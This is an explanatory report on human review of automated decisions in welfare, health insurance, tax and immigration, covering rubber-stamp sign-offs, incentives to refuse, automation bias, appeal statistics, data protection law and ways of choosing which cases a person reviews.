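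The weakness of this design is delay. If the department hired only 15 reviewers, they would finish 6,600 cases a year, and somebody joining the queue after one year would wait about six months. That would be on top of the wait for the assessment itself, which averaged 53.5 days in October 2025. The department had finished fewer than a quarter of its existing reviews when Pugh gave evidence. If a person has a progressive illness, her needs may have changed by the time a reviewer who has never met her opens her file.

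The department could fund care at the level the assessor chose until the central office decides. This would remove most of the harm from waiting, but it would also let assessors override the result without review while a case is in the queue.

A review route reserved for exceptional circumstances needs fewer reviewers because it excludes most disagreements. It would allow review for someone with a rare combination of illnesses that the algorithm handles badly. But if the algorithm gives slightly too little support to everyone with moderate dementia, the route may exclude them all because none of their cases is exceptional.

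Overrides of a person's priority should be treated separately from overrides of funding. When an assessor moves one person up the queue, others whom the assessor has not met move down. A central office can compare the people waiting, so referring cases to it makes more sense for priority than for funding, provided that urgent referrals take days rather than months. For funding levels, it seems better to let assessors override the result and record their reasons, since they have usually seen how the person copes at home.

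That preference depends on assessors being mostly right when they disagree with the algorithm, and the studies of bail judges and child protection workers conflict on whether other officials are. Before changing the law, the department could test this by having assessors record the level they would have chosen, with no effect on anyone's funding. Researchers could later check whether people with a disputed level went into hospital or residential care more often than similar people without one. At the Senate hearing, officials could not say how many times delegates had challenged the algorithm's result.

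## Sign-off and appeals that rarely change the result

If the Australian government let aged care assessors override the algorithm, they might still rarely do so. In many organisations, a person must approve the software's result and is free to reject it. But that person may have only seconds for each case, see nothing except the result, or face consequences for disagreeing.

### A hundred hours for 300,000 refusals

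The American health insurer Cigna used a program called PxDx to check whether the test or treatment on a claim was one Cigna accepted for the patient's diagnosis. If it was not, the claim went to a Cigna doctor, who signed the refusal. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer can refuse it on medical grounds.

ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims in this way over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work, enough time for only 400 careful 15-minute reviews. A former Cigna doctor said they signed refusals in batches, about 50 every ten seconds.

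Cigna called the report biased and incomplete. It described PxDx as a simple matching tool that speeds up payment for routine, inexpensive procedures. It also said that nobody lost care, because the review takes place after treatment. But a patient whose claim is refused may then have to pay the bill. The doctor's signature was a formality if the refusals needed no medical judgement, and 1.2 seconds was not enough time for any that did.

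### What it costs to disagree

Reviewers with more time can still have a reason to agree. Suppose the invented benefits agency has software recommend a decision on every claim, and a caseworker must approve or reject each recommendation. Her target is 60 claims in a 450-minute working day. Reading a file takes seven minutes, so reading all 60 takes 420. She can accept a recommendation with one click, but she must spend 15 minutes writing a justification to reject one. The remaining 30 minutes give her time to reject two recommendations a day.

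Suppose a reviewer must sign off on 60 claims a day and the software gets one in ten wrong. She will see about six errors a day, but she can correct only two without missing her target. She could skim the files to save time, but then she would notice fewer errors. If she meets the target by letting the other four errors through, the agency's records will show that she agreed with 58 of 60 recommendations, and a manager may conclude that the software is 97% accurate.

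Agencies have a fair reason to ask for justifications, since unexplained overrides can conceal favouritism or carelessness. But when only overrides need a justification, agreeing takes less work. An agency could also ask for a short reason in a random share of agreements, and exclude the time spent on justifications from the target. Australia would need to do something similar if it asked aged care assessors to record their reasons for overriding the algorithm.

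De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026), in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, looked at a Dutch city where caseworkers use a program called Avola, which applies coded welfare law and recommends whether someone qualifies for benefits. The city's public algorithm register stresses that the caseworker has the final say. A legal adviser from a civil society organisation objected that the register cannot show the conditions in which caseworkers decide. The adviser suggested that they might be short of time and might have to write a report, which quality assurance staff then check, whenever they depart from Avola's recommendation.

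This is informed conjecture. The study's eight participants came from the city's administration, the municipal ombudsman and civil society organisations, and none was a caseworker. De Troya and colleagues add their own conjecture that caseworkers may trust Avola because it seems merely to apply the law, and so could fail to notice that it had used an out-of-date record.

The city would have had difficulty finding out. Its impact assessment said that errors happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. That is hard to know without counting the errors. Complaints go to the caseworker who handled the case, and the researchers think the city may never combine them to look for patterns.

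### How far people defer to software

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated results. A person may accept wrong advice despite evidence against it, or miss a problem because the software raised no alarm.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, as it does for caseworkers. People with a more favourable attitude to AI also corrected fewer wrong suggestions.

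In another experiment, reported in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), people first made an identification on their own, then saw an AI system's recommendation and could change their answer. Members of the American public switched to a wrong answer on the system's advice in 9% of trials, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9%. Military training may explain the gap, though cadets differ from the public in many other ways.

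Both rates are fairly low, possibly because the participants had committed to an answer before they saw the advice. A caseworker who opens a file with "refuse" already on the screen has no earlier answer to defend. Agencies could copy the experiment and hide the recommendation until the caseworker has entered her own view. Some studies found that this improves decisions, but it also loses much of the time the software was meant to save.

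People can also trust software too little. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises research showing that people often discount an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than the human alternative. *Man and machine* cites an experiment in which participants changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. It also cites several court studies that found frequent overrides.

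These findings are compatible, because a reviewer can accept the software's mistakes and also reject its correct decisions. The number of overrides is therefore a poor measure of the quality of the review. If an agency's staff almost never disagree with the software, the software may be excellent or the staff may be inattentive.

The evidence a reviewer can see probably matters more, as it did for the call workers in Allegheny County, who could check the original records. A software-generated explanation is a poor substitute for such evidence. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites studies in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when they were wrong. He also cites an evaluation of live facial recognition in London, where police officers judged the system's matches correct three times as often as they actually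 were.

### Contractors paid for refusals

In January 2026, the US government began testing the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, which combines software, human sign-off and payment by results. Medicare, the federal health insurance for older and disabled people, had mostly paid for treatment without requiring advance approval. Under WISeR, doctors in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington can request approval for 13 services, including spinal injections for pain. If they treat the patient without requesting it, a contractor reviews the claim before Medicare pays. Six technology companies do the reviews with the help of AI, and the test runs until the end of 2031.

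The government had reason to check these services. According to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*, Medicare's spending on skin substitutes, one of the 13, had risen nearly 700% in two years, and the health department's inspector general had raised concerns about fraud.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, requires a licensed clinician to review every refusal before the contractor issues it. This is a sensible place for the check, since a wrong refusal can leave someone in pain. The description of this safeguard in CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* covers the reviewer's qualifications but not how long to spend on a case.

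According to the same document, CMS pays contractors a share of the average regional cost of each service they refuse, after some adjustments, and nothing for an approval. EFF, a digital rights group that sued CMS to obtain its records, puts the share at up to 20%. HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of the programme, gives a figure of up to 25% in *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used*. It also reports that CMS's actuary warned of "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible".

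Suppose a contractor receives 100 requests for a $1,000 procedure, and 20 of them do not meet Medicare's criteria. If the contractor keeps 20% of the savings, it earns $4,000 before adjustments by refusing those 20. If it also refuses ten valid requests and the doctors give up, it earns $6,000. CMS pays less for inaccurate or late decisions, but according to records that EFF obtained, a low quality score reduces the payment by only 5–10%, so this contractor would still earn at least $5,400.

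The example assumes that doctors give up after a refusal. They can resubmit a request as often as they like, and the contractor bears the cost of handling each resubmission and earns nothing from an overturned refusal. CMS also audits decisions and can withhold payment from a contractor or expel it. These safeguards work best for patients whose doctors persist.

The early results are mixed and hard to interpret. EFF's records show that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. CMS required Virtix to submit a plan to correct its performance. Contractors are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. In Ohio, the contractor warned CMS a month before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would temporarily approve every request automatically, so early approval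 rates there would not reflect its reviewers' decisions.

Some evidence from Texas suggests that people did change results. An EFF complaint, quoted by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine, cites a Washington Post analysis in which the approval rate rose from 62% at first to 84% "after human review". If both figures cover the same requests, people approved 22 of every 38 that had not been approved at first. That would fit the Texas contractor's claim that it uses its technology only to automate approvals, never to refuse care. However, HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare* describes the 62% as requests approved on the doctor's first try, so some of the increase may have come from doctors sending better paperwork.

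Use of the 13 services fell by about 20% in the six states compared with the rest of the country, according to a research letter in the medical journal JAMA described in TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash*. The researchers could not tell whether the treatment patients lost was wasteful or needed. Some of the decline may come from doctors who stopped offering the procedures, and their patients would not appear in any count of refusals.

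On 16 July 2026, Senate Republicans defeated an attempt to end the programme, as Olsen (2026) reported in *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*. Democrats have since won control of Congress. Legal 500's *5 Things To Know About Healthcare Policy After The Midterms* (2026) lists blocking WISeR among the House Democrats' proposals for their first hundred hours, though any new law would need the president's agreement or enough votes to override his veto. CMS plans to add more services to the programme and exempt doctors who reliably follow the rules.

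### What appeal figures cannot show

Organisations accused of careless refusals often point out that few people appeal, while their critics point out that most appeals succeed. Both were true in 2024 of Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million requests. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of those refusals, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least in part.

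Neither figure gives the share of refusals that were wrong. Suppose two agencies each refuse 10,000 claims, and every appeal reaches the right answer. One agency explains the refusal in its letters, so people can tell whether they have a case. The other writes only "not eligible", so people who were wrongly refused are no more likely to appeal than those who were rightly refused.

| | Clear letters | Vague letters |
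|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| Appeals against wrong refusals | 400 | 400 |
| Appeals against correct refusals | 100 | 100 |
| Share of refusals appealed | 5% | 5% |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 80% | 80% |

The two agencies would publish identical appeal figures, although one is wrong in 10% of its refusals and the other in 80%. Someone who took the low appeal rate as a sign of accuracy would greatly underestimate the second agency's error rate. Applying the 80% success rate of appeals to every refusal would greatly overestimate the first agency's error rate and match the second's only by luck.

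By the same reasoning, the Medicare Advantage figures show little about how many refusals were wrong. Of all refusals, 9.3% were appealed successfully (11.5% × 80.7%), 2.2% were appealed unsuccessfully, and 88.5% were not appealed. If every appeal reached the right answer, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from about 9% to 98%. Even the 9% is uncertain, because a doctor may have supplied a missing document with the appeal, and the insurer may have been right to refuse without it.

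Appeal rates also change for reasons unrelated to accuracy. KFF found that people appealed 7.5% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2019 and 11.5% in 2024. Insurers may have made more mistakes, or patients may have learned that appeals often succeed. People are less likely to appeal when they are ill or when the sum is small. ProPublica reported that when Cigna considered adding one test to PxDx, it expected only about 5% of patients to appeal.

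An agency that reran the same program for every appeal could reject them all, so a low success rate for appeals doesn't show that the original decisions were correct. Appeals also rarely reveal mistakes in the claimant's favour, since few people appeal against a payment they should not have received.

Successful appeals are still useful to an agency that reads them, because if several people win for the same reason, the software may have a fault. But to estimate how many refusals are wrong, the agency has to review a random sample of all refusals, including those that were never appealed. In a sample of 100, a careful reviewer would find about ten errors at the first agency and about 80 at the second.

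### What the law counts as human involvement

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent.

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted "solely" automated decisions, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". He found the documents by searching, and ten concerned American risk tools he had picked for being controversial, so the proportions would not hold for policies in general.

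The word "solely" leaves a gap because an organisation can argue that one click by an employee takes a decision outside the rule. European regulators say in their guidance that rubber-stamping does not count as human involvement, but none of the seven policies that required meaningful involvement defined it precisely. Green found three recurring ideas in these policies: the reviewer should be able to override the software, understand how it works, and consider all relevant information instead of depending on the software's result. He argues that letting reviewers override the software often makes decisions worse and that the other two are very hard to achieve.

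In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that letting it change sentences raises the concerns the court was trying to avoid.

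The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in Article 22 on 7 December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the applicant might be unable to challenge the score as a decision by SCHUFA, and the lender could not explain it to her.

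After this ruling, an organisation cannot escape Article 22 just by having an employee sign off at the end of the process. Whether the employee draws strongly on a score depends on what she does in practice, so the organisation needs to know how often and why she departs from it. A benefits office that keeps no such records would struggle to show that its caseworkers make the decisions themselves.

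The United Kingdom's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's version of Article 22 with provisions that took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define how much involvement is meaningful, but anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can add detail through regulations.

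The same Act relaxed the restriction that this test triggers. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions without one of the old exceptions, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must tell the person about the decision and let her comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. An organisation with a token reviewer therefore has less to lose by admitting that its software decides. Admitting this is more honest than having someone sign off in 1.2 seconds, but protection then depends on people challenging decisions afterwards, and the appeal figures suggest that most will not.

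The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would list the situations in which organisations may make solely automated decisions. It would also let them rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the same decision. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must approve the proposal before it can become law.

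### Evidence before adoption

Green would keep human reviewers, but he wants agencies to prove that reviewers can catch the software's errors before using it, instead of assuming they can. An agency would have to explain in writing why software should play any part in the decision. It would also have to test whether people can oversee the software, first with members of the public in a laboratory and then with the staff who do the job, and keep monitoring the staff after the launch. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan before the agency could use the software. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

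He also argues that when an organisation presents its frontline staff as the safeguard, they become the obvious people to discipline, while the managers who bought the system can say that it worked as intended. For example, Detroit police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

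The proposal would delay useful software along with harmful software, and an agency that fails the test may keep using a bad manual process that nobody has tested. Much of Green's evidence is about predictions, so it is less relevant to caseworkers who check facts. Laboratory results may also be too optimistic, because participants do not have to finish 60 claims a day.

An agency could avoid that last problem by testing reviewers during ordinary work. For example, it could add 50 invented claims to a month's queue, each with a mistaken recommendation to refuse, without telling the caseworkers which they are. If they caught 45, the review would be worth paying for, but if they caught three, the agency would learn that its safeguard does not work before relying on it for real claimants. The faulty scores in Allegheny County amounted to an accidental test of this kind.

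## Sending the right cases to a person

A caseworker who spends fifteen minutes on each file can review 30 files in a working day. An agency that decides 100,000 claims a month would need roughly 160 caseworkers to review every claim at that pace, and its software would save it very little. It therefore has to choose which claims the reviewers see. Triage means sorting cases so that software decides some and a person examines the others.

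### What one review is worth

Whether a case deserves a reviewer's time depends on four quantities:

```
value of a review = chance the decision is wrong
                    × harm if it is wrong
                    × chance the reviewer corrects it
                    − cost of the review
```

Suppose the invented benefits agency decides 100,000 claims a month. Its staff can review 5,000 of them at a cost of 20 each, and they correct 80% of the wrong decisions they review. If the software wrongly refuses a monthly claim, the claimant loses 200. If it wrongly cancels her benefit, she loses 2,400, because she needs a year to get it back.

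| Kind of decision | Number | Chance of error | Harm per error | Value of a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 80,000 | 1% | 200 | −18.40 |
| Income close to the limit | 10,000 | 20% | 200 | 12 |
| Cancellation | 10,000 | 10% | 2,400 | 172 |

The agency could draw its 5,000 cases at random. It could instead pick those with an income close to the limit, where the software is most likely to be wrong. Or it could weight the chance of error by the harm an error would cause, and so pick cancellations.

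| Selection | Errors corrected | Harm prevented | Harm prevented minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 152 | 118,400 | 18,400 |
| Low confidence | 800 | 160,000 | 60,000 |
| Weighted by harm | 400 | 960,000 | 860,000 |

Weighting cases by harm corrects half as many errors as selecting cases with low confidence, but it prevents six times as much harm. An agency that judges its reviewers by how many errors they find would choose the wrong method.

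These figures assume that the reviewers are effective. If they caught only three of 50 planted mistakes, they would correct 6% of errors, and reviewing a cancellation would prevent an average of 14.40 of harm at a cost of 20. The formula also leaves out correct decisions that reviewers wrongly overturn. If they reinstate 2% of the people whose benefit the agency rightly cancelled, and each of those mistakes costs the public 2,400, the value of reviewing a cancellation falls from 172 to about 129. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overrode, so their overrides did more harm than good.

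Someone also has to put a number on harm, which is an implementation choice. An agency that counts only public money would treat a wrong cancellation as harmless, or even as a saving, and would send its reviewers to look for overpayments instead.

Claims arrive day by day, so an agency cannot rank a whole year's cases before it starts reviewing. It has to save some reviews for later cases. Pokharel and colleagues modelled a caseworker who faces this problem with a limited number of overrides. Staff may not ration their reviews well. In the St. Louis records, caseworkers departed from the predicted placement most often early in the fiscal year, though staffing and intake schedules could also explain that.

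### Written lists of exceptions

The simplest way to select cases is to use a fixed list of conditions. The software might send a claim to a caseworker whenever the claimant is under 18, mentions hardship or is about to lose her benefit. Anyone can read such a list and check whether the software follows it.

Finland's Administrative Procedure Act contains a rule of this kind. Since May 2023, an authority may decide a matter automatically only if, in the authority's prior assessment, nothing in it needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already considered the points that do. People must also write the software's decision rules in advance. Under this rule, software could pay the invented benefit to a claimant who earns 900. If she earned 1,040 and pleaded hardship, an official would have to decide whether the hardship was undue, and the software could then handle the rest of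 the claim.

Finland's rule depends heavily on the authority's prior assessment of which decisions need individual consideration. Applied correctly, it would have prevented Australia's automatic cancellations, because a law saying an official "may" cancel plainly calls for such consideration. But the Australian department that drafted the word "may" believed its amendment had changed nothing, and an authority with the same belief would have put cancellations on the list of decisions to automate.

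Meta has adopted a similar division for decisions about its own products. In May 2025, the US public broadcaster NPR reported that internal documents described a plan to automate up to 90% of staff reviews of whether product changes could harm users or their privacy. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an instant decision. Meta said it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep human expertise for novel and complex issues.

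A questionnaire can cover only the risks its designers already know about, so a new kind of risk may produce ordinary answers. According to NPR, human review would also no longer be the default, and the team building the product would decide whether to request it. That team has a reason not to request it, because it wants to launch the product.

### Cases where the software is unsure

Many machine-learning systems attach a probability to each answer. An agency can send a case to a person whenever that probability falls below a cut-off. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, so that, for example, about 90% of the answers with a probability of 90% are right. Coded rules produce no probability, but an agency can use a rough equivalent, such as how close a claimant's income is to the limit.

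By the value formula, a review is worthwhile when the chance of error is greater than the cost of the review divided by the harm it can be expected to prevent if the decision is wrong. In the example, this puts the cut-off at 20 ÷ (200 × 0.8), or 12.5%, for a monthly refusal and 20 ÷ (2,400 × 0.8), or about 1%, for a cancellation. The two types of decision therefore need different cut-offs. If the agency had enough reviewers, it should accept the software's monthly refusals at 90% confidence but have a person check its cancellations even at 98%.

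Low confidence also doesn't indicate whether a person would do better. Suppose the software is wrong about 40% of claims that depend on conflicting medical reports, and caseworkers are wrong about 38%. The software is wrong about 20% of claims from people with irregular hours, but caseworkers, who can ring the employer, are wrong about only 2%. If claims are selected for low confidence, caseworkers get the medical claims, where they lower the error rate by only 2 percentage points. They would lower it by 18 points on the claims from people with irregular hours.

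Learning to defer is a method for finding those claims. Developers collect past cases for which they know the software's answer, the caseworker's answer and the right answer. They train a model to predict, from the features of a new case, whether the software or the caseworker is more likely to be right. The model passes the case to a person when the expected improvement justifies the review. David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced the method under this name in 2018. In their experiments with simulated decision-makers, it could make the combined decisions more accurate and less biased. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag showed in 2020 how to train a single model that treats "ask a person" as one more possible answer.

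The method needs data that agencies seldom have. Caseworkers must have decided a broad range of cases, including easy ones, without being influenced by the software. The data must also include the right answers, which no record contains for a standard like undue hardship. The model's predictions reflect how well the old caseworkers did with the old workload. If the agency replaces those caseworkers with new recruits, or sends them twice as many files, the predictions about whether a caseworker or the software does better may no longer hold.

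### Letting the person ask

A claimant often knows something that no filter can detect, such as a late payment from her employer, so an agency can let her ask for a person before the software decides.

German tax law lets taxpayers send their own cases to an official. Since 2017, the Fiscal Code has let tax offices issue assessments entirely by software unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. The tax return must include a place for taxpayers to enter information they think needs an official's attention, and using it counts as such a reason. Taxpayers do not have to prove that their case is unusual, or wait for a wrong assessment and then object to it.

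This route costs little when few people use it, but it favours people who know that their case is unusual. As with appeals, the people who ask are not necessarily those with the most to lose. A casual worker whose income the software will miscalculate has no reason to write anything in the box, because she does not know how the software will count her wages.

The agency can help claimants spot errors by showing them the figure that will decide their claim. The message "we have counted your income as 2,600 a month" would alert a woman who earned 600 to the mistake. Australia's Robodebt letters showed yearly totals, which gave people no such warning.

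### Errors that no filter looks for

None of the filters described so far would send that casual worker's claim to a person. The converting program counts her income as 2,600, far above the limit of 1,000, so a filter for borderline incomes would not flag it. A model trained on the program's past decisions would predict a refusal with near certainty. Weighting by harm would not help either, because the agency has recorded the harm as one month's payment, although the program will refuse her every following month too.

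The filters fail because their designers shared the developers' belief about what income means. A filter can find only cases that look doubtful on a measure its designers thought of.

Training a filter on the results of past reviews can make this worse. If reviewers have only checked self-employed people, every error on record will involve a self-employed person. The filter will then send reviewers more self-employed people, and the mistakes the agency is also making about casual workers will never enter its training data.

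An agency can escape this problem with random checks, in which reviewers examine cases drawn by chance in order to estimate how often automatic decisions are wrong. Suppose reviewers examine 400 claims and find 20 errors, an error rate of 5%. The usual 95% margin of error is

```
1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 400) = 0.021
```

or about two percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 3% and 7%. The margin is widest, at 4.9 points, when half of the decisions are wrong. It hardly depends on how many claims the agency decides, so 400 is as informative about ten million claims as about 100,000. To halve the margin, the agency would have to review 1,600. If reviewers find no errors at all in 400 claims, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, which is 750 wrong decisions in 100,000.

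Faults that affect few people may take several samples to find. If 500 of the 100,000 claimants are casual workers, a sample of 400 will contain two of them on average, and one wrong refusal might look like an isolated mistake. After three monthly samples, reviewers would expect to have seen six wrong refusals, all with the same cause.

These checks use reviews that could have gone to cancellations. Taking 400 of the 5,000 reviews for a random sample reduces the harm prevented by about 67,000 a month, or 7%. But if the sample leads the agency to correct its treatment of the 500 casual workers, the correction prevents 100,000 of harm a month from then on.

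German tax offices that use automated risk filters to decide which returns need investigation must also, under the Fiscal Code, select a sufficient number of cases at random for full examination by officials. Officials must also examine the cases that the filter picks out, remain able to pick others themselves, and regularly review whether the filter works. The Code does not specify how many random cases are sufficient. It also forbids publishing details of the filters if that could endanger the even and lawful collection of tax, so outsiders have little chance of judging whether enough cases are chosen.

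Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays most of the country's benefits, uses random checks to estimate fraud and error. DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system, Financial Year Ending (FYE) 2025* explains that staff drew about 12,900 claims at random, or 0.05% of all claims for the benefits measured that year. They looked at the records, then asked the claimants for evidence such as tenancy agreements. Without this evidence, a reviewer would miss any error in the file itself.

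The National Audit Office, which audits British government spending, used these estimates to qualify DWP's accounts for the 38th year running (*Report on Accounts*, 2026). DWP does not sample every benefit every year. It carries forward old rates for some, and for benefits it has never measured, it usually uses the rate of a similar one. Even so, sampling covered 91% of benefit spending in 2025–26.

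### Universal Credit reviews in Britain

DWP also runs a much larger programme of reviews that are mostly not random. Since 2022, its Targeted Case Review has re-examined existing claims for Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. The National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) describes the process. Simple rules select claims with activity or circumstances that suggest a higher risk of error, and DWP adds some claims at random to see whether new kinds of error are appearing. The claimant has two weeks to send evidence, mostly online, and then answers questions by telephone. If she misses the deadline, DWP may suspend her payment.

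The department is now testing a machine-learning model to choose which Universal Credit claims to review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. DWP says its staff will still make every decision and that some of the model's criteria must stay confidential. Researchers at the Administrative Fairness Lab object that only 21% of reviews identify payment errors, which means many people go through an intrusive process that finds no error.

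The department's own figures agree with theirs. DWP's *Targeted Case Review Management Information* (2025) counts 1,149,940 reviews up to March 2025, of which 243,600, or 21%, found something incorrect and about 906,000 found nothing wrong. The 21% includes people DWP was underpaying, so it is not a rate of fraud or even of overpayment.

Whether 21% is too low depends on the other quantities in the formula. DWP credits the reviews with saving £1,168 million, which is about £4,800 for each incorrect claim. The National Audit Office puts spending on the programme at about £358 million, or £311 a review. On those figures, the average review saves roughly £700 after costs, even though four out of five find no error.

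The £700 doesn't count the harm that reviews did to claimants. It would fall to zero if each of the 906,000 fruitless reviews had done about £890 worth of harm. Few probably did that much, but a person whose payment stopped for several weeks may have lost more. Bennett, Meers and Tomlinson (2026), in *Fraud and Fair Process in Benefits Administration*, interviewed 22 claimants who had been through a review and concluded that the scheme raises significant questions about fair process. The savings figure is also partly a forecast, because DWP has to estimate how long each overpayment would have continued undetected.

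DWP's description of its savings method covers only overpayments, so finding an underpayment presumably adds nothing to the total. Yet the National Audit Office reports that officials' mistakes led to underpayments of £1.2 billion in 2025–26, and that claimants missed out on another £3.7 billion because of their own errors. Training a model to maximise savings would not reward it for finding any of these people.

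The share of reviews that find an error fell from 32% in the programme's first year to 24% and then 20%, while the number of reviews rose from about 24,000 to 924,000 a year. The fall is consistent with DWP starting with the most suspicious claims. Universal Credit payments were also becoming more accurate, with overpayments falling from 12.4% of spending in 2023–24 to 9.7% in 2024–25 and 8.5% in 2025–26.

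In 2024–25, the targeted reviews found errors in 20% of claims, while DWP's random sample for its official statistics found them in 24%. Taken at face value, these figures mean that the department would have found more errors by selecting claims at random. DWP replied that the two exercises are hard to compare, because the random sample counts any error of 10p or more and the targeted reviews aim at larger ones. This is reasonable, since a method that weights cases by harm can find fewer errors and still do more good, but it does not show that the rules work better than random selection. DWP could test this by comparing the money found per review in targeted claims with the money found per review in the claims it already adds to the programme at random. The new model should have to pass the same test.

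Targeted reviews can also reveal common causes of error, a benefit the formula leaves out. They showed DWP that many people were failing to report changes in their circumstances, so the department is introducing a periodic request for everyone to confirm their details. It expects this to save around £1 billion over five years. If the request works, it will prevent these errors without DWP having to identify the right claims to review.

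### What an earlier British model showed

Since 2022, DWP has used a machine learning model to check requests for advances, which are early payments to new Universal Credit claimants. The model scores each request for risk and sends the high-scoring ones to a caseworker. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) says that the department mixes these with a randomly chosen control group and removes the scores. The caseworker is not told that a referral came from the model, so she has less reason to be suspicious from the start.

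DWP compared the two groups and found that the model is about three times as effective as random selection at identifying risky requests. Most of the people it refers may still be honest. If 1% of all requests were fraudulent, about 3% of the referred ones would be.

The control group has not given DWP a measure of the amount of fraud. Schofield (2025), then the department's top official, told MPs in a letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, that DWP had no formal programme of random enquiries into advances and so could not give precise statistics. DWP estimated fraud and error on advances at between zero and £60 million a year. Caseworkers had rejected about 7,000 of the model's referrals in three years, which saved less than £5 million, although Schofield thought that DWP's wider controls had prevented much more.

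The department also checked whether the model treated groups differently. It compared how often the model referred people in each group with how often caseworkers then rejected their requests. Claimants aged 45 and over were more likely to be referred than those aged 35 to 44, but their referrals were less likely to be correct. This is good evidence that the model sends too many older people for review.

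The result for foreign nationals is harder to interpret. The model referred them more often than British nationals, and caseworkers rejected the same share of referrals in both groups. DWP treats this as an inconsistency, and the National Audit Office describes foreign nationals as over-referred. But suppose the model refers 5% of requests from British nationals and 10% of requests from foreign nationals, and caseworkers reject 30% of the referrals in each group. Caseworkers then reject 1.5% of all British requests and 3% of all foreign ones. This difference could mean that the model is correctly finding more fraud among foreign nationals, or that caseworkers are quicker to reject them. Careful checks of a large enough random sample of requests, by people who do not know the applicant's nationality, could distinguish between these explanations.

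The median delay for honest applicants was one day. That is a modest burden compared with the Universal Credit reviews, but a day matters to someone who asked for an advance because she has no money.

### Approving by software and refusing by hand

Canada's immigration department, IRCC, has chosen a simpler safeguard. Its automated systems can approve an application, but according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026), none can refuse one or recommend that an officer refuse it.

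The best-known example handles visitor visas. IRCC began using it in 2018 for online applications from China and India and extended it to the rest of the world in 2022. The software identifies simple applications, such as those from certain people whom Canada has approved for a visit in the past ten years, and finds them eligible. An officer still checks for criminal or security problems and makes the final decision. For all other applications, the software only sorts the files by complexity, and officers assess eligibility. IRCC's *Advanced Data Analytics to Sort and Help Process Temporary Resident Visa Applications* (2022) reports that eligibility checks on simple files became 87% faster. The department also has officers fully review a share of the files the software found eligible, to check that it is working as intended.

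The Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department* lists two programmes in which software can issue the final approval with no officer involved: the electronic travel authorisation and the emergency scheme for Ukrainians. Officers wrote the rules for both. For visitor visas, the immigration department (IRCC) combined officers' rules with data analysis.

*Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) examines the official impact assessment of the visa system and an outside review by Canada's National Research Council. The model is a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of simple questions. The reviewers suggested trying more complex techniques, but IRCC kept the tree because people can follow its reasoning. According to the assessment, officers do not see the rules or the results of the software's analysis. The assessment rates the effect on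 people's rights and freedoms as "little to no impact", partly because the software only makes favourable decisions.

This design has considerable advantages. An officer makes every refusal and could have decided otherwise, and an error in the software's approval rules cannot by itself keep anyone out of Canada. Applicants with simple cases also benefit. But those whose cases go to an officer can be worse off than before, depending on what the agency does with the time it saves.

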